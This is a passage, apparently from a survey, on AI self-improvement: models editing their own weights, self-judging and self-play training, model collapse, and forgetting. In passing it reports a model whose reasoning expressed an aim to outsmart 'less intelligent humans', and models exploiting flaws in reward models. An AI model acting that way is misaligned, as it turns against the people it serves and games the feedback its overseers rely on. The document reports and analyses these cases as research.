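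Takehi and colleagues expect language models to replace today's optimisers, the small programs that compute gradient steps. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, disagrees. Astra wrote four pairs of texts, compared the small model's activity on looping and non-looping text, and trimmed the weights responsible for the looping. Goedecke argues that a competent researcher would have done the same. He compares editing weights to editing a compiled program byte by byte, which is possible but usually worse than changing the source code and recompiling. On this view, AI will speed up AI research by improving training.

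The Qwen repair supports Goedecke's view. Some of the other experiments are harder to dismiss, since Astra also wrote whole networks from scratch. One of these played a simplified version of the video game Breakout and averaged 517.4 points, compared with 25.3 for a network that Takehi and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning. But as Maier explains, Astra first devised a rule (work out where the ball will land and move the paddle there) and then expressed it as weights. That takes real skill, but not the same skill as understanding trained weights. Nobody compared the network with the same rule written as ordinary code.

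### A model edits its own weights

Takehi and colleagues suggested a model that edits itself as future work, and Fan and colleagues took up the idea seventeen days later with larger models from the same Qwen family. The 27-billion-weight model improved from 57.2% to 63.8% through a procedure they call a session.

Each session starts with a diagnosis, in which the model answers 256 practice maths problems. The researchers' software then reports how many answers were right, how many ran out of room before finishing, and what share of the finished answers were right. On each later turn, the model writes a short rationale and takes one action. It can run Python code on its weights, have a copy of itself answer practice problems, or read its *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. It may run the copy up to 20 times and code up to 200 times, within a few hours.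 The software blocks gradients and optimisers. The model's edits affect only the copy, so it keeps reasoning with its original weights.

In the session where the 27-billion-weight model first submitted an edit, answers could be at most 4,096 word fragments long. The diagnosis showed that 80.5% of them ran out of room, while 96% of those that finished were correct. The model concluded that its reasoning was sound but too long, and looked for something in its weights that kept it going. For this kind of edit the software provided a formula:

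$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \alpha\,u u^{\top} W$$

$W$ is a matrix that a layer uses to compute its output, and $u$ is a direction in the hidden state, written as a list of numbers scaled to length one. Before the edit, the layer's output for an input $x$ is $Wx$. The number $u^{\top}Wx$ measures how much of this output points along $u$, and the edit removes a fraction $\alpha$ of that part. For example, if the output is $(2, 1)$ and $u$ is $(0.6, 0.8)$, then $u^{\top}Wx = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the edit subtracts $0.05 \times 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.06, 0.08)$, which leaves $(1.94, 0.92)$. The part along $u$ shrinks from 2 to 1.9, and the part at right angles to $u$ stays the same.

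The model had to choose $u$, $\alpha$ and the layer. It first tried late layers, where hidden states differed most between finished and unfinished answers, but its tests mostly showed that these edits did harm. It then moved to layer 8, set $u$ to the difference between the average hidden states of 20 unfinished and 20 finished answers, and removed 5% of that direction from two matrices.

To judge an edit, the model used a *paired test*, in which the original and the edited copy answer the same problems with the same random seeds. Let $g$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For problem $i$, with $n$ answers from each version, the difference is

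$$d_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(g_{ij}^{\text{edited}} - g_{ij}^{\text{original}}\right)$$

If the original gets three out of eight right and the edited copy gets five, $d_i$ is 0.25. The estimated gain $\hat\delta$ is the average of $d_i$ over $m$ problems, and its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\delta) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(d_i - \hat\delta\right)^2}$$

As with the email router, comparing both versions on the same problems keeps an easy or hard batch from being mistaken for a change in the model. All three tests of the layer-8 edit favoured it, and the model submitted it. The edit raised accuracy by 1.1 points on 490 problems that no session had used, with eight answers per problem and a limit of 16,384 word fragments. An edit with no effect would do that well about 4% of the time.

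### Where the 6.6 points came from

Fan and colleagues then ran eight more sessions with a further safeguard. The software held back 300 practice problems, tested the model's chosen edit on 256 of them and showed the model the result, after which the model could submit the edit or withdraw it. It withdrew in five sessions. In three of those its own tests had already ruled out everything it tried, and in the other two the final check showed a gain of only 0.2 points. It submitted an edit in the remaining three:

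| Session | Edit | Gain in the final check | Gain on the 490 unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add 3.0 to the time-step bias in 7 layers | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2 | Apply the formula in layer 63 with $\alpha = 5$ | 6.6 points | 4.0 points |
| 8 | Add 0.5 to the time-step bias in 48 layers | 2.5 points | 6.6 points |

In session 8, the model made the best edit without using the formula. It added the same number to the time-step bias in every layer that keeps a running memory of the text so far, which is most of its layers. This bias affects how quickly that memory fades. The edit is closer to adjusting a setting than to finding and repairing a faulty part, though the model had to find the setting and guess which way to change it.

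Nearly all of the gain came from more answers finishing. Before the edit, 33.6% of answers to the unseen problems ran out of room and 66.4% finished. The model got 57.2% of all answers right, which is 86% of those that finished. After session 8's edit, 26.1% ran out of room and 73.9% finished. Accuracy rose to 63.8%, which is again 86% of the finished answers. At that rate, the extra 7.5% of answers that finished account for about 6.5 of the 6.6 points gained. The pattern was the same after session 2's edit, when 28.8% ran out of room and 86% of the rest were correct.

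Finishing more often is useful, since an unfinished answer is worthless and the edited model needs no extra computing per answer. But this is a much more modest result than "the model improved its own mathematics". Only 5.6% of the original model's answers were stuck in repetition, so most of those that hit the length limit were still in progress, and a higher limit would presumably have let some of them finish. Testing the unedited model with a limit of 32,768 word fragments would show how much computing the edit saves. It would also help to test the edit on other tasks, because a memory that fades faster could plausibly hurt a model that needs a detail from far back in a long document, and short maths problems would not reveal this.

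Fan and colleagues also write that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the eight sessions. Each submitted edit replaced the one before, and the scores went from 57.8% to 61.3% to 63.8%. But each session restarted from the original weights with only the random seed changed, so the order of the scores was due to chance. Three different scores in random order have a one in six chance of being in ascending order. If session 8 had run first, later sessions would have replaced the best edit with worse ones.

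### Smaller models and a damaged copy

Fan and colleagues argue that the ability to edit oneself appears only once a model reaches a certain size. Nine out of ten pieces of code that the 2-billion-weight model wrote failed to run, and it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4-billion-weight model tested its edits 17 times. Each time, the unedited copy solved 40% to 50% of the problems and the edited copy solved none, yet the model kept adding edits until the very end, when it withdrew them all. The 9-billion-weight model, whose edit cut its accuracy to zero, had mostly added random noise. It tested the result only on problems that it already got wrong, so the test could not detect a loss of accuracy.

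The models behaved very differently, but the evidence about the effect of size is weak. Each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights, with answers of up to 16,384 word fragments. The 27-billion-weight model also failed to improve itself at that limit, and withdrew its edit. It succeeded only in sessions with a shorter limit, which made each test quicker and so allowed more tests. The smaller models never had the shorter limit.

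All four sizes did face one other task under the same conditions. Fan and colleagues took a copy of each model and overwrote eight rows of one matrix with noise, which left the copy unable to solve anything. They told the model only that some values were corrupted. Because a working repair certainly existed, this experiment is cleaner than editing a healthy model, where a failed edit might mean either that the model edits badly or that no edit would have helped.

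Only the 27-billion-weight model found one. For each matrix it examined, it compared the largest weight with the median weight. The ratio was 1,397 in one matrix and at most 163 in the others. The model capped every weight beyond 15 times the median in that matrix and in 19 others. The copy's accuracy on 200 unseen problems rose from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised it to 55.0%, so the 19 unnecessary changes reduced the gain by 22 points. The model had tested the repair only on text, but the repair also raised accuracy on six sets of image problems from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

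"Self-repair" overstates what happened, since the model doing the repair was running on healthy weights and fixing a separate, damaged copy. The fault was also conspicuous. Fan and colleagues had tried weaker noise, which barely affected the model, and settled on noise 200 times as large as the normal spread of the weights. A programmer who knew nothing about language models could have found the fault by looking for extreme numbers. The 9-billion-weight model still missed it, and did not follow up when its code printed a spread for the damaged matrix about eight times that of any other.

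Nothing in these sessions depended on a model editing its own weights. The 27-billion-weight model examined its own weights by running code and reading numbers, just as Astra examined another model's. To test whether a model has special insight into its own weights, researchers could give it the same session on a different model of similar size and compare the gains.

### Which decisions the models made

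| Decision | SEAL | Fan and colleagues' sessions |
|---|---|---|
| When to start | A program starts an update for each passage or puzzle | Researchers open a session |
| What goal | Researchers choose the test to do well on | Researchers ask for better maths and fewer unfinished answers |
| What data | The model writes it, or picks ways to vary given examples | The model picks which practice problems to study |
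| What method | Researchers choose LoRA; for puzzles, the model picks some settings | The model chooses which weights to change and how |
| How to check the result | Questions and answers that people supplied | The model's own paired tests and, in the later sessions, a fixed final check |
| Whether to release it | Nobody releases anything; the program discards each updated model | The model submits the edit or withdraws it |

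Fan and colleagues hand over the most control in the last row, because in the earlier systems people either made that decision or wrote a rule that made it. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that destroyed the model. The 27-billion-weight model did better in the eight later sessions, where five edits reached the final check. It submitted the three that had gained at least twice their standard error and withdrew the two that had gained less than one standard error. The email router's one-line release rule, which requires a gain of 1.64 standard errors, would have made the same five choices. Like the model, the rule could not have distinguished session 1's edit from session 8's, since both gained 2.5 points in the check.

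## Can a model judge its own progress?

SEAL learned to write useful training data only because people supplied a test with every passage. A system that trained itself for years would need a steady supply of such tests, or would have to grade its own work. Wu and colleagues list feedback quality among the central limits on self-improvement.

### What a judge has to add

Suppose a model trains on everything it writes, with no selection. It gives each possible answer $y$ the probability $p_\theta(y)$, and training makes the sampled answers more likely. On average, the pushes on the weights add up to

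$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities always sum to one. In a real sample the pushes don't cancel exactly, but what is left over is noise.

Now add a judge. The model answers 100 problems and gets 60 right. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so 54 right and 12 wrong answers go into the training set, which is then 54/66, or 82%, right. A judge that accepted half of each kind would pass 30 right and 20 wrong, and the share would stay at 60%. In general, if the judge accepts right answers at rate $a$ and wrong ones at rate $b$, it multiplies the odds of a right answer by $a/b$:

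$$\frac{60}{40}\times\frac{0.9}{0.3} = 4.5 = \frac{54}{12}$$

A second round with the same judge would raise the odds to 13.5 to 1, or 93% right, only if the judge's mistakes were independent from one round to the next. If it always accepts the same 12 wrong answers, a model that has learned to repeat the accepted answers will have them all accepted again, and the share of right answers will stay at 82%.

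### Proofs, programs and games

Ordinary programs give the most reliable measure of a model's progress. A proof checker can confirm that each step follows from the ones before, a computer can run a program's tests, and the rules of Go determine who won, so DeepMind's AlphaZero could learn by playing against itself. Scores of this kind are called *verifiable rewards*. A reward model trained on people's preferences only approximates what they want. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that the model being trained can find where this approximation fails.

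Checking programs have limits too. A proof checker can't determine whether a theorem is the one somebody wanted, and tests cover only the cases their writer thought of. For most tasks, such as giving advice or writing a story, no checking program exists.

### The model as judge

In 2024, Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced *self-rewarding language models*, in which one model writes several replies to a prompt, scores them, and is then trained to prefer the replies it scored highest. *Meta-rewarding*, a later extension, has the model grade its own judgements too, so training also changes how it judges.

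Judging its own answers can help a model improve if it recognises a right answer more reliably than it produces one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while, but checking 89 × 97 takes seconds. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that self-training depends on this gap between generating and verifying. Training on verified answers adds no information beyond what the weights and the checking procedure already contain, but it lets the model do directly what it could previously work out slowly. The researchers expect a large gap in mathematics and almost none in correcting grammar, while in healthcare checking may even be harder than answering.

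In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Yuda Song and colleagues measured the gap by having models score their own answers and calculating how much accuracy rose when the high-scoring answers counted for more. The gap tended to grow with the amount of computing used to train the model. It was close to zero on factual questions, which makes sense because a model that doesn't know a date can't check it either.

An answer's style can also bias a model that judges it. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead the judge. GPT-5.1 preferred the better answer 54% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 only 36%, where guessing would give 50%. With a rubric, a written list of criteria, they reached 75%. The comparisons were chosen to mislead, so these figures understate how well the models judge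 ordinary answers. But a model in training tends to learn to give such misleading answers, since longer and more confident answers are easy to produce. If a person writes a rubric for each task, the model still needs human help to judge its answers.

### Voting and confidence

A model can also compare its answers with one another instead of using a judge. It attempts a problem many times, treats the most common answer as correct, and receives a reward for each attempt that matches.

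Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, but the model answers 15 in 50% of its attempts, 12 in 30%, and something else in the rest. The most common answer, 15, wins the vote, so training rewards it until the model gives it almost every time.

The average score can still go up. In a set of 100 problems, for example, the most common answer might be right on 60 and wrong on the other 40. If the right answer appears in 60% of attempts at the first group and 30% of attempts at the second, a single attempt is right 48% of the time ($0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.3$). Training the model until it always gives its most common answer raises that to 60%. But before training, 16 attempts at one of the 40 harder problems had a 99.7% chance of including the right answer at least once, and after training the model never gives it. Once every attempt agrees, the vote also provides no further training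 signal.

Rewarding confidence has the same weakness, because a model can be confidently wrong. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists several methods of this kind, which reward answers that the model itself gives a high probability.

### Absolute Zero

Two systems from 2025 had models write their own problems, and they differ mainly in what checks the answers. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), Python does the checking. The model starts from one program that returns its input. In one role, the proposer, the model writes a new program and an input for it. Python runs the program twice, and the system keeps the task if both runs finish with the same output and the program uses no packages from a list of risky ones.

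In its other role, the solver, the same model tackles three kinds of puzzle. It predicts a program's output, finds an input that would produce a given output, or writes a program to fit some examples. Python checks the answer, and a right one earns 1. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's average success rate $\bar r$ on the task:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

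The proposer's reward is highest for tasks that the solver barely manages, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. One success in eight attempts gives the proposer 0.875, while four give it 0.5.

Training raised a 7-billion-weight coding model's average over coding and maths benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of that size, trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected, scored 48.6. The lead is small, since two of the six maths benchmarks are AIME competitions with 30 problems each, and the earlier model would have closed the gap with six or seven more right answers there. Models trained on human-selected maths problems also stayed ahead in maths, where the best scored 45.8, compared with 39.1 for the new model.

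More surprisingly, the model gained 15.2 points in maths by practising only on its own coding puzzles, while comparable models trained on human-selected coding problems gained 0.65 on average. Larger models gained more overall, from 5.7 points at 3 billion weights to 13.2 at 14 billion.

When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the proposer untrained, following its prompt, the overall score fell by only 1.4 points. Most of the benefit seems to come from having plenty of tasks with reliable answers.

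Python checks only the answers, not the reasoning that led to them. A version based on Meta's Llama 3.1 once wrote, in the middle of a puzzle, that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans". The reward does not discourage such a passage if the answer is right.

### R-Zero and its falling label quality

R-Zero has no outside checker. Huang and colleagues made two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver attempts each question ten times and the most common answer becomes the label. If a share $\hat p$ of the attempts agree with it, the Challenger earns

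$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right|$$

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. The reward peaks when half the attempts agree. In each round, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver trains on those where between three and seven of the ten attempts match the label.

This creates a conflict. The questions worth practising on are the ones that split the Solver's attempts, and those are also the ones where its vote is least trustworthy. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each round and compared the labels with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they assumed were all correct:

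| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that were right | 79% | 69% | 63% | not measured |
| Average maths score, 4-billion-weight model (42.6 before training) | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

By round 3, more than a third of the labels were wrong, so training rewarded wrong answers. The score still rose slightly before it dropped. A smaller model, with 0.6 billion weights, peaked after one round, so greater size delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Huang and colleagues call the falling label accuracy a potential bottleneck, but they did not test whether it caused the drop. They could test this by correcting the wrong labels and rerunning the fourth round.

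The drop isn't visible from within the loop. The Challenger keeps adjusting its questions so that about half of the Solver's attempts agree, which keeps the agreement rate much the same whether the Solver is getting better or worse. Huang and colleagues found the peak using benchmarks whose answers came from people.

| Decision | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| When to start | Researchers start the run; software repeats the rounds | Researchers start the run; software repeats the rounds |
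| What goal | Researchers choose coding puzzles and set the rewards | Researchers choose maths and set the rewards |
| What data | The model writes programs and inputs | The Challenger writes questions |
| What method | Researchers | Researchers |
| How to check the result | Python during training, public benchmarks afterwards | The Solver's votes during training, public benchmarks afterwards |
| Whether to release it | Researchers | Researchers |

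A weaker signal doesn't always give a worse result. When Huang and colleagues ran Absolute Zero on the same 4-billion-weight model, it ended up scoring about three points lower than R-Zero in maths. R-Zero practises maths directly while Absolute Zero practises coding, and for a few rounds that direct practice mattered more than Absolute Zero's clean labels.

### The follow-ups of 2026

Several newer systems try to improve R-Zero's questions. *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that R-Zero's repetition penalty compares only wording and only within one batch, so the Challenger can return to an old theme in a later round or test the same skill in different words. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) argues that the Challenger's reward measures how uncertain the solver is, not whether solving the question would improve it. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) doesn't train the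 question-writer at all. But it still takes its labels from the solver's own answers, so better questions don't solve the labelling problem.

Other systems change the feedback. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge that trains alongside the challenger and solver. *Dr. Zero* (2026) relies on an external search environment, and *Agent0* gives its agents tools. A search engine adds information by returning documents that the model didn't write. A judge that starts from the same weights as the solver can help only to the extent that the model is better at checking answers than at producing them.

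So far, gains from self-generated data tend to fade after about three rounds. Yu and colleagues trained two maths models on answers labelled by the models themselves. The larger model's score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, and further rounds added little or did harm. *FormulaSPIN* (2026), which trains a model to write spreadsheet formulas, found the best trade-off between performance and cost at three or four rounds, even though the quality of the self-generated formulas kept improving. Liu and colleagues argue that the data from such loops eventually contains nothing new that the model can learn. Their remedies include larger models and fresh material from outside.

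### Model collapse

When models train on model output without any selection, only noise accumulates. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits. They called this degradation *model collapse*.

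When a model generates the training text for its successor, rare material disappears first. If a word makes up one in every 1,000 words and the model generates 1,000 words, there is a 37% chance that the word won't appear. If it doesn't, a successor trained only on that text can't recover it.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that Shumailov's team had mostly thrown away the old data at each step, whereas in practice new text joins the old. A simple case shows how much this matters. Suppose each model learns just one number, the average of its training data, from $n$ examples with variance $\sigma^2$. If each generation trains only on the previous model's output, every step adds an independent error of variance $\sigma^2/n$, and after $k$ generations the total is $k\sigma^2/n$. If the data accumulate instead, the newest batch makes up only $1/k$ of the pool, so its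 error counts for $1/k$ as much:

$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{k^2}\right) < 1.65\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

After 20 generations, the variance has grown twentyfold in the first case and by 60% in the second. The increase in the second case never passes 65%, however long the process continues.

Researchers now mostly agree that training only on synthetic data leads to collapse and that keeping real data helps. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable in the synthetic-only case and lists accumulating real data as a remedy. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable for a simple statistical model and finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. But according to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), accumulating real data prevents collapse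 only under certain mathematical conditions, and a biased choice of which samples to keep can speed up collapse. This matters for self-training because a judge that favors long answers makes a biased choice of samples.

Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "collapse" means. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress, which seems to contradict the reassuring results. But *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if it does significantly worse than it would have done with the same amount of natural data. A model can meet that definition and still be usable, whereas Shumailov's models had become useless. Keeping real data in the training set prevents a model from becoming useless, but may not prevent it from doing worse than it would have with natural data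 alone.

### Sharpening or new ability?

Even when the feedback is reliable, a higher score may mean that the model has learned to do something new, or only that it does more consistently what it could already do occasionally, which researchers call *sharpening*. The usual test is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. In the voting example, training raised pass@1 from 48% to 60% and lowered pass@16 from nearly 100% to 60%, which is pure sharpening.

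In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues reported the same pattern for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given hundreds. If training with perfect labels only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce, training it on its own votes is unlikely to do more.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) gives the most detailed recent evidence for sharpening. Yang compared 20 released models with the models they started from on maths and physics problems, and split each change in score into three parts: finishing within the length limit, being right once finished ("reliability"), and solving problems that the original model had finished eight times and got wrong every time ("reach"). With tight limits, finishing made up 82% of the change, much as it did when Fan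 and colleagues' model edited its own weights. When the limits left enough room, most of the gain was in reliability. Reach never added more than 2.1 points. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that the trained model had solved and the original had not, and only about five held up on repeated sampling or a close reading.

All 20 models started from models that had already learned to reason at length by training on stronger models' reasoning, so there may have been less for reinforcement learning to add.

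Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested sharpening more directly. Reinforcement learning had raised a 4-billion-weight model's score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They sampled from the original model's distribution raised to the fourth power, which favours outputs that were already likely. In the voting example, this would take the answer 15 from 50% to about 87%. Sampling this way brought no consistent gain on AIME. They then generated text with the original model, but used the trained model's next word fragment wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of the fragments and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the original model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%.

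So the training changed a small number of decisions, and amplifying the original model's top choices doesn't reproduce those changes. But a fragment that isn't the model's top choice may well be its second, so the result is compatible with a subtler kind of sharpening.

The best case for new ability comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe's *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026). They trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language of symbol-rewriting rules, so they knew everything it had seen. One rule shortens "ae" to "c", and another "bc" to "a". The model then had to reduce long strings to a single symbol, and was rewarded only for the right final symbol. On the harder problems, solutions that applied one rule at a time exceeded the 256-fragment limit.

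With reinforcement learning, the model began to combine rules, going from "bae" straight to "a". It reused these shortcuts on new problems and reliably solved problems from the two hardest levels within 16 attempts, where the original model had failed in all 1,024 attempts. The gains from fine-tuning only on successful attempts, the method SEAL used, soon levelled off. The model trained this way didn't learn from failures, so it kept copying invalid steps that happened to do no harm in successful attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in a language model with 4 billion weights that simplified logic circuits.

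These results conflict less than they seem to. Abdulsalam and colleagues made their problems hard by making the ordinary solution too long. Yang counts a problem towards reach only if the original model finishes every attempt, so Yang's method would classify most of the new shortcuts as improvements in finishing. Whether a shortcut built from known steps is a new ability depends partly on the definition, though much of mathematics is done by building such shortcuts.

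*Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that the question has no single answer because the effect of training depends on what the model can already do. In line with this, *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to a model partway through its initial training and found that both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on school maths problems. *KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent did better in two attempts after training than in sixteen before it, but sixteen is far fewer than the hundreds of attempts at which Yue and colleagues saw the original models catch up.

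Problems that a model never solves are the hardest case. The usual training method compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the average $\bar r$ of its group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

Here $\sigma_r$ is the spread of the rewards and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every $r_i$ and the average are zero, so $\hat A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, even with a perfect checker. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around this by using an outside teacher model. In each of three rounds, the teacher wrote worked solutions to 20 problems at the edge of the model's ability, and reinforcement learning followed. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while reinforcement learning without the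 teacher lowered it by 0.5.

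## What happens when a model keeps updating itself?

SEAL's training loop discards each updated model. A model that learned while in use would keep its updates, so each update would start from weights that all the earlier ones had changed.

### How new training overwrites old skills

Catastrophic forgetting happens because different skills use the same weights. Suppose the spam filter gives "invoice" a weight of −2 and a genuine email contains no other word with a weight, so its spam probability is 12%. Then scammers start sending messages that say "urgent invoice". The weight for "urgent" starts at 0, so these messages also score −2. Both words appear in every scam message, so each gradient step raises both weights by the same amount. By the time the score reaches +2, "urgent" is at 2 and "invoice" is at 0. The scam messages now get a spam probability of 88%, but the genuine email's has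 risen to 50%.

Weights of 4 for "urgent" and −2 for "invoice" would have caught the scam just as well without flagging the genuine emails. Training didn't find them because the new data contained no genuine invoices, so the loss didn't penalize the change. A language model has the same problem with billions of weights, and nobody can list which skills each one affects.

Zweiger and colleagues measured the effect in SEAL. They gave the model eight passages in a row, let it train on a self-edit for each, and kept the updated weights. After every update, they tested it on the earlier passages. Accuracy on those passages declined gradually but didn't collapse. SEAL had no protection against this because its reward covered only the current passage and didn't penalize self-edits that damaged performance on the others. The researchers suggest adding such a penalty.

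### Replaying old material

The oldest remedy is *replay*, which mixes old examples with new ones. A few genuine invoices in each batch would have kept the filter's "invoice" weight down. In *In-Cell Learning*, a model learned batches of facts one after another. Replaying earlier batches raised its retention of the first batch from 19.3% to 84.8% after five later updates. Even so, it recalled only 31.0% of all 3,000 facts, versus 61.2% when trained on them all at once. Its score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test that the replay didn't cover, fell by 13.7 points.

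A company that downloads an open model rarely has the original training data to replay. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that the model can supply a substitute. They gave it only the marker that opens a text, and it produced passages resembling its training data. During fine-tuning, they penalised any change in the model's predictions on these passages. The size of the change is the *KL divergence* between the old probabilities $p$ and the new ones $q$:

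$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The penalty is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ more. With this penalty, a model with a billion weights learned Verilog, a language for designing chips, and its scores on three tests of general knowledge barely fell.

Replay fails when a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained one tiny model on 20 word fragments per weight and another on 17,000. The first learned Spanish without losing English, but the second lost some English with every gain in Spanish. This could matter because developers train some small commercial models on as many as 60,000 fragments per weight.

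The replayed material also has to be varied. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, taught a 4-billion-weight model to classify opinions in Chinese texts. Its average accuracy on four unrelated tests dropped by 4.3 points without replay and by 4.0 points when it rehearsed one old task, but rose by about one point when it rehearsed four. Replay also takes up training time. When Cho and colleagues used 59 of 256 training examples for replay in another experiment, the gain on the new task fell from 1.2 points to 0.5.

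### Protecting the important weights

*Elastic weight consolidation*, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, puts the protection on the weights themselves. Training minimises

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*})^2$$

where $\theta_i^{*}$ is the value of weight $i$ after the old training, $F_i$ is its importance and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each term works like a spring that pulls a weight back to its old value, and important weights get stiffer springs. To find $F_i$, the program measures how sharply the model's log-probabilities on old data respond to that weight, then squares the result and averages it. In the spam filter, each genuine invoice contributes $p(1-p)$, or about 0.105, to the importance of "invoice". The word "urgent" never appeared in the old data, so its importance is zero.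 With a strong enough penalty, "invoice" stays near −2, "urgent" climbs to about 4, and the filter reaches the solution that plain training missed.

The method must store an old value and an importance for every weight, which for an 8-billion-weight model means 16 billion extra numbers. It also treats each weight separately, although two weights may matter only in combination. It measures importance at the old values, so the estimate gets worse as the weights move. Over many updates, it holds more and more weights close to their old values, which leaves the model less freedom to learn.

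### Adding new weights

Another approach is to freeze the old weights and train only new ones, as LoRA does. Deleting the new weights restores the old model exactly. While they are in place, though, they alter the model's output on every subject, so it can forget even though its old weights haven't changed. When Marek and colleagues taught mathematics to a model with 205 million weights, it learned less and forgot more with LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning.

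Keeping a separate set of added weights for each skill prevents interference, but the system must then choose the right set for each request, and neither set may suit a task that needs two skills. A sparser version gives the model a large bank of memory slots and updates only the few that the new material uses most. Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta reported in 2025 that learning new facts this way cut the score on an older set of questions by 11%, compared with 71% for LoRA and 89% for full fine-tuning.

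### Training on the model's own outputs

Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, even without added measures to prevent it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-weight language model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use. With reinforcement learning, scores on unrelated tests hardly changed as the new skill improved. With supervised fine-tuning, the models reached similar scores on the new task, but their scores on the unrelated tests fell much more. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports the same difference.

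Their explanation is about how far the model's answers to the new task move from its old ones. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, A and B, and the old model gives A 30% of the time, B 10%, and a wrong answer 60%. Reinforcement learning rewards A and B equally, so a model that reaches 90% accuracy might give A 67.5% of the time and B 22.5%, keeping their old 3:1 ratio. Fine-tuning on human-written examples that always use B could reach the same accuracy with A at 1% and B at 89%. The KL divergence from the old model, a measure of this shift, is 0.75 in the first case and 1.88 in the second.

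This divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. The distance the weights had moved predicted forgetting less consistently. When Shenfeld and colleagues picked the labels that kept the divergence as small as possible, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Forgetting therefore seems to depend on which answers the model learns to give, and reinforcement learning helps because it draws them from answers the model already gives.

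This also limits the method. A model that has never read about an event will almost never guess the right date, so there is nothing to reward. Most tasks also have no reliable checker.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way around both problems. One copy of the model sees a question with a worked example, and a second copy sees only the question and writes an answer. Training moves the second copy's probabilities for each word fragment towards those of the first. The model trains on its own writing, while the new information comes from the example. A 7-billion-weight model learned three skills in turn this way and kept the earlier ones, whereas under ordinary fine-tuning each skill decayed as soon as training on the next began. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the method uses about 2.5 times the computation and takes about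 four times as long. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on a 3-billion-weight model, which was too weak to learn much from the worked examples. Even the larger model lost a little of its older ability.

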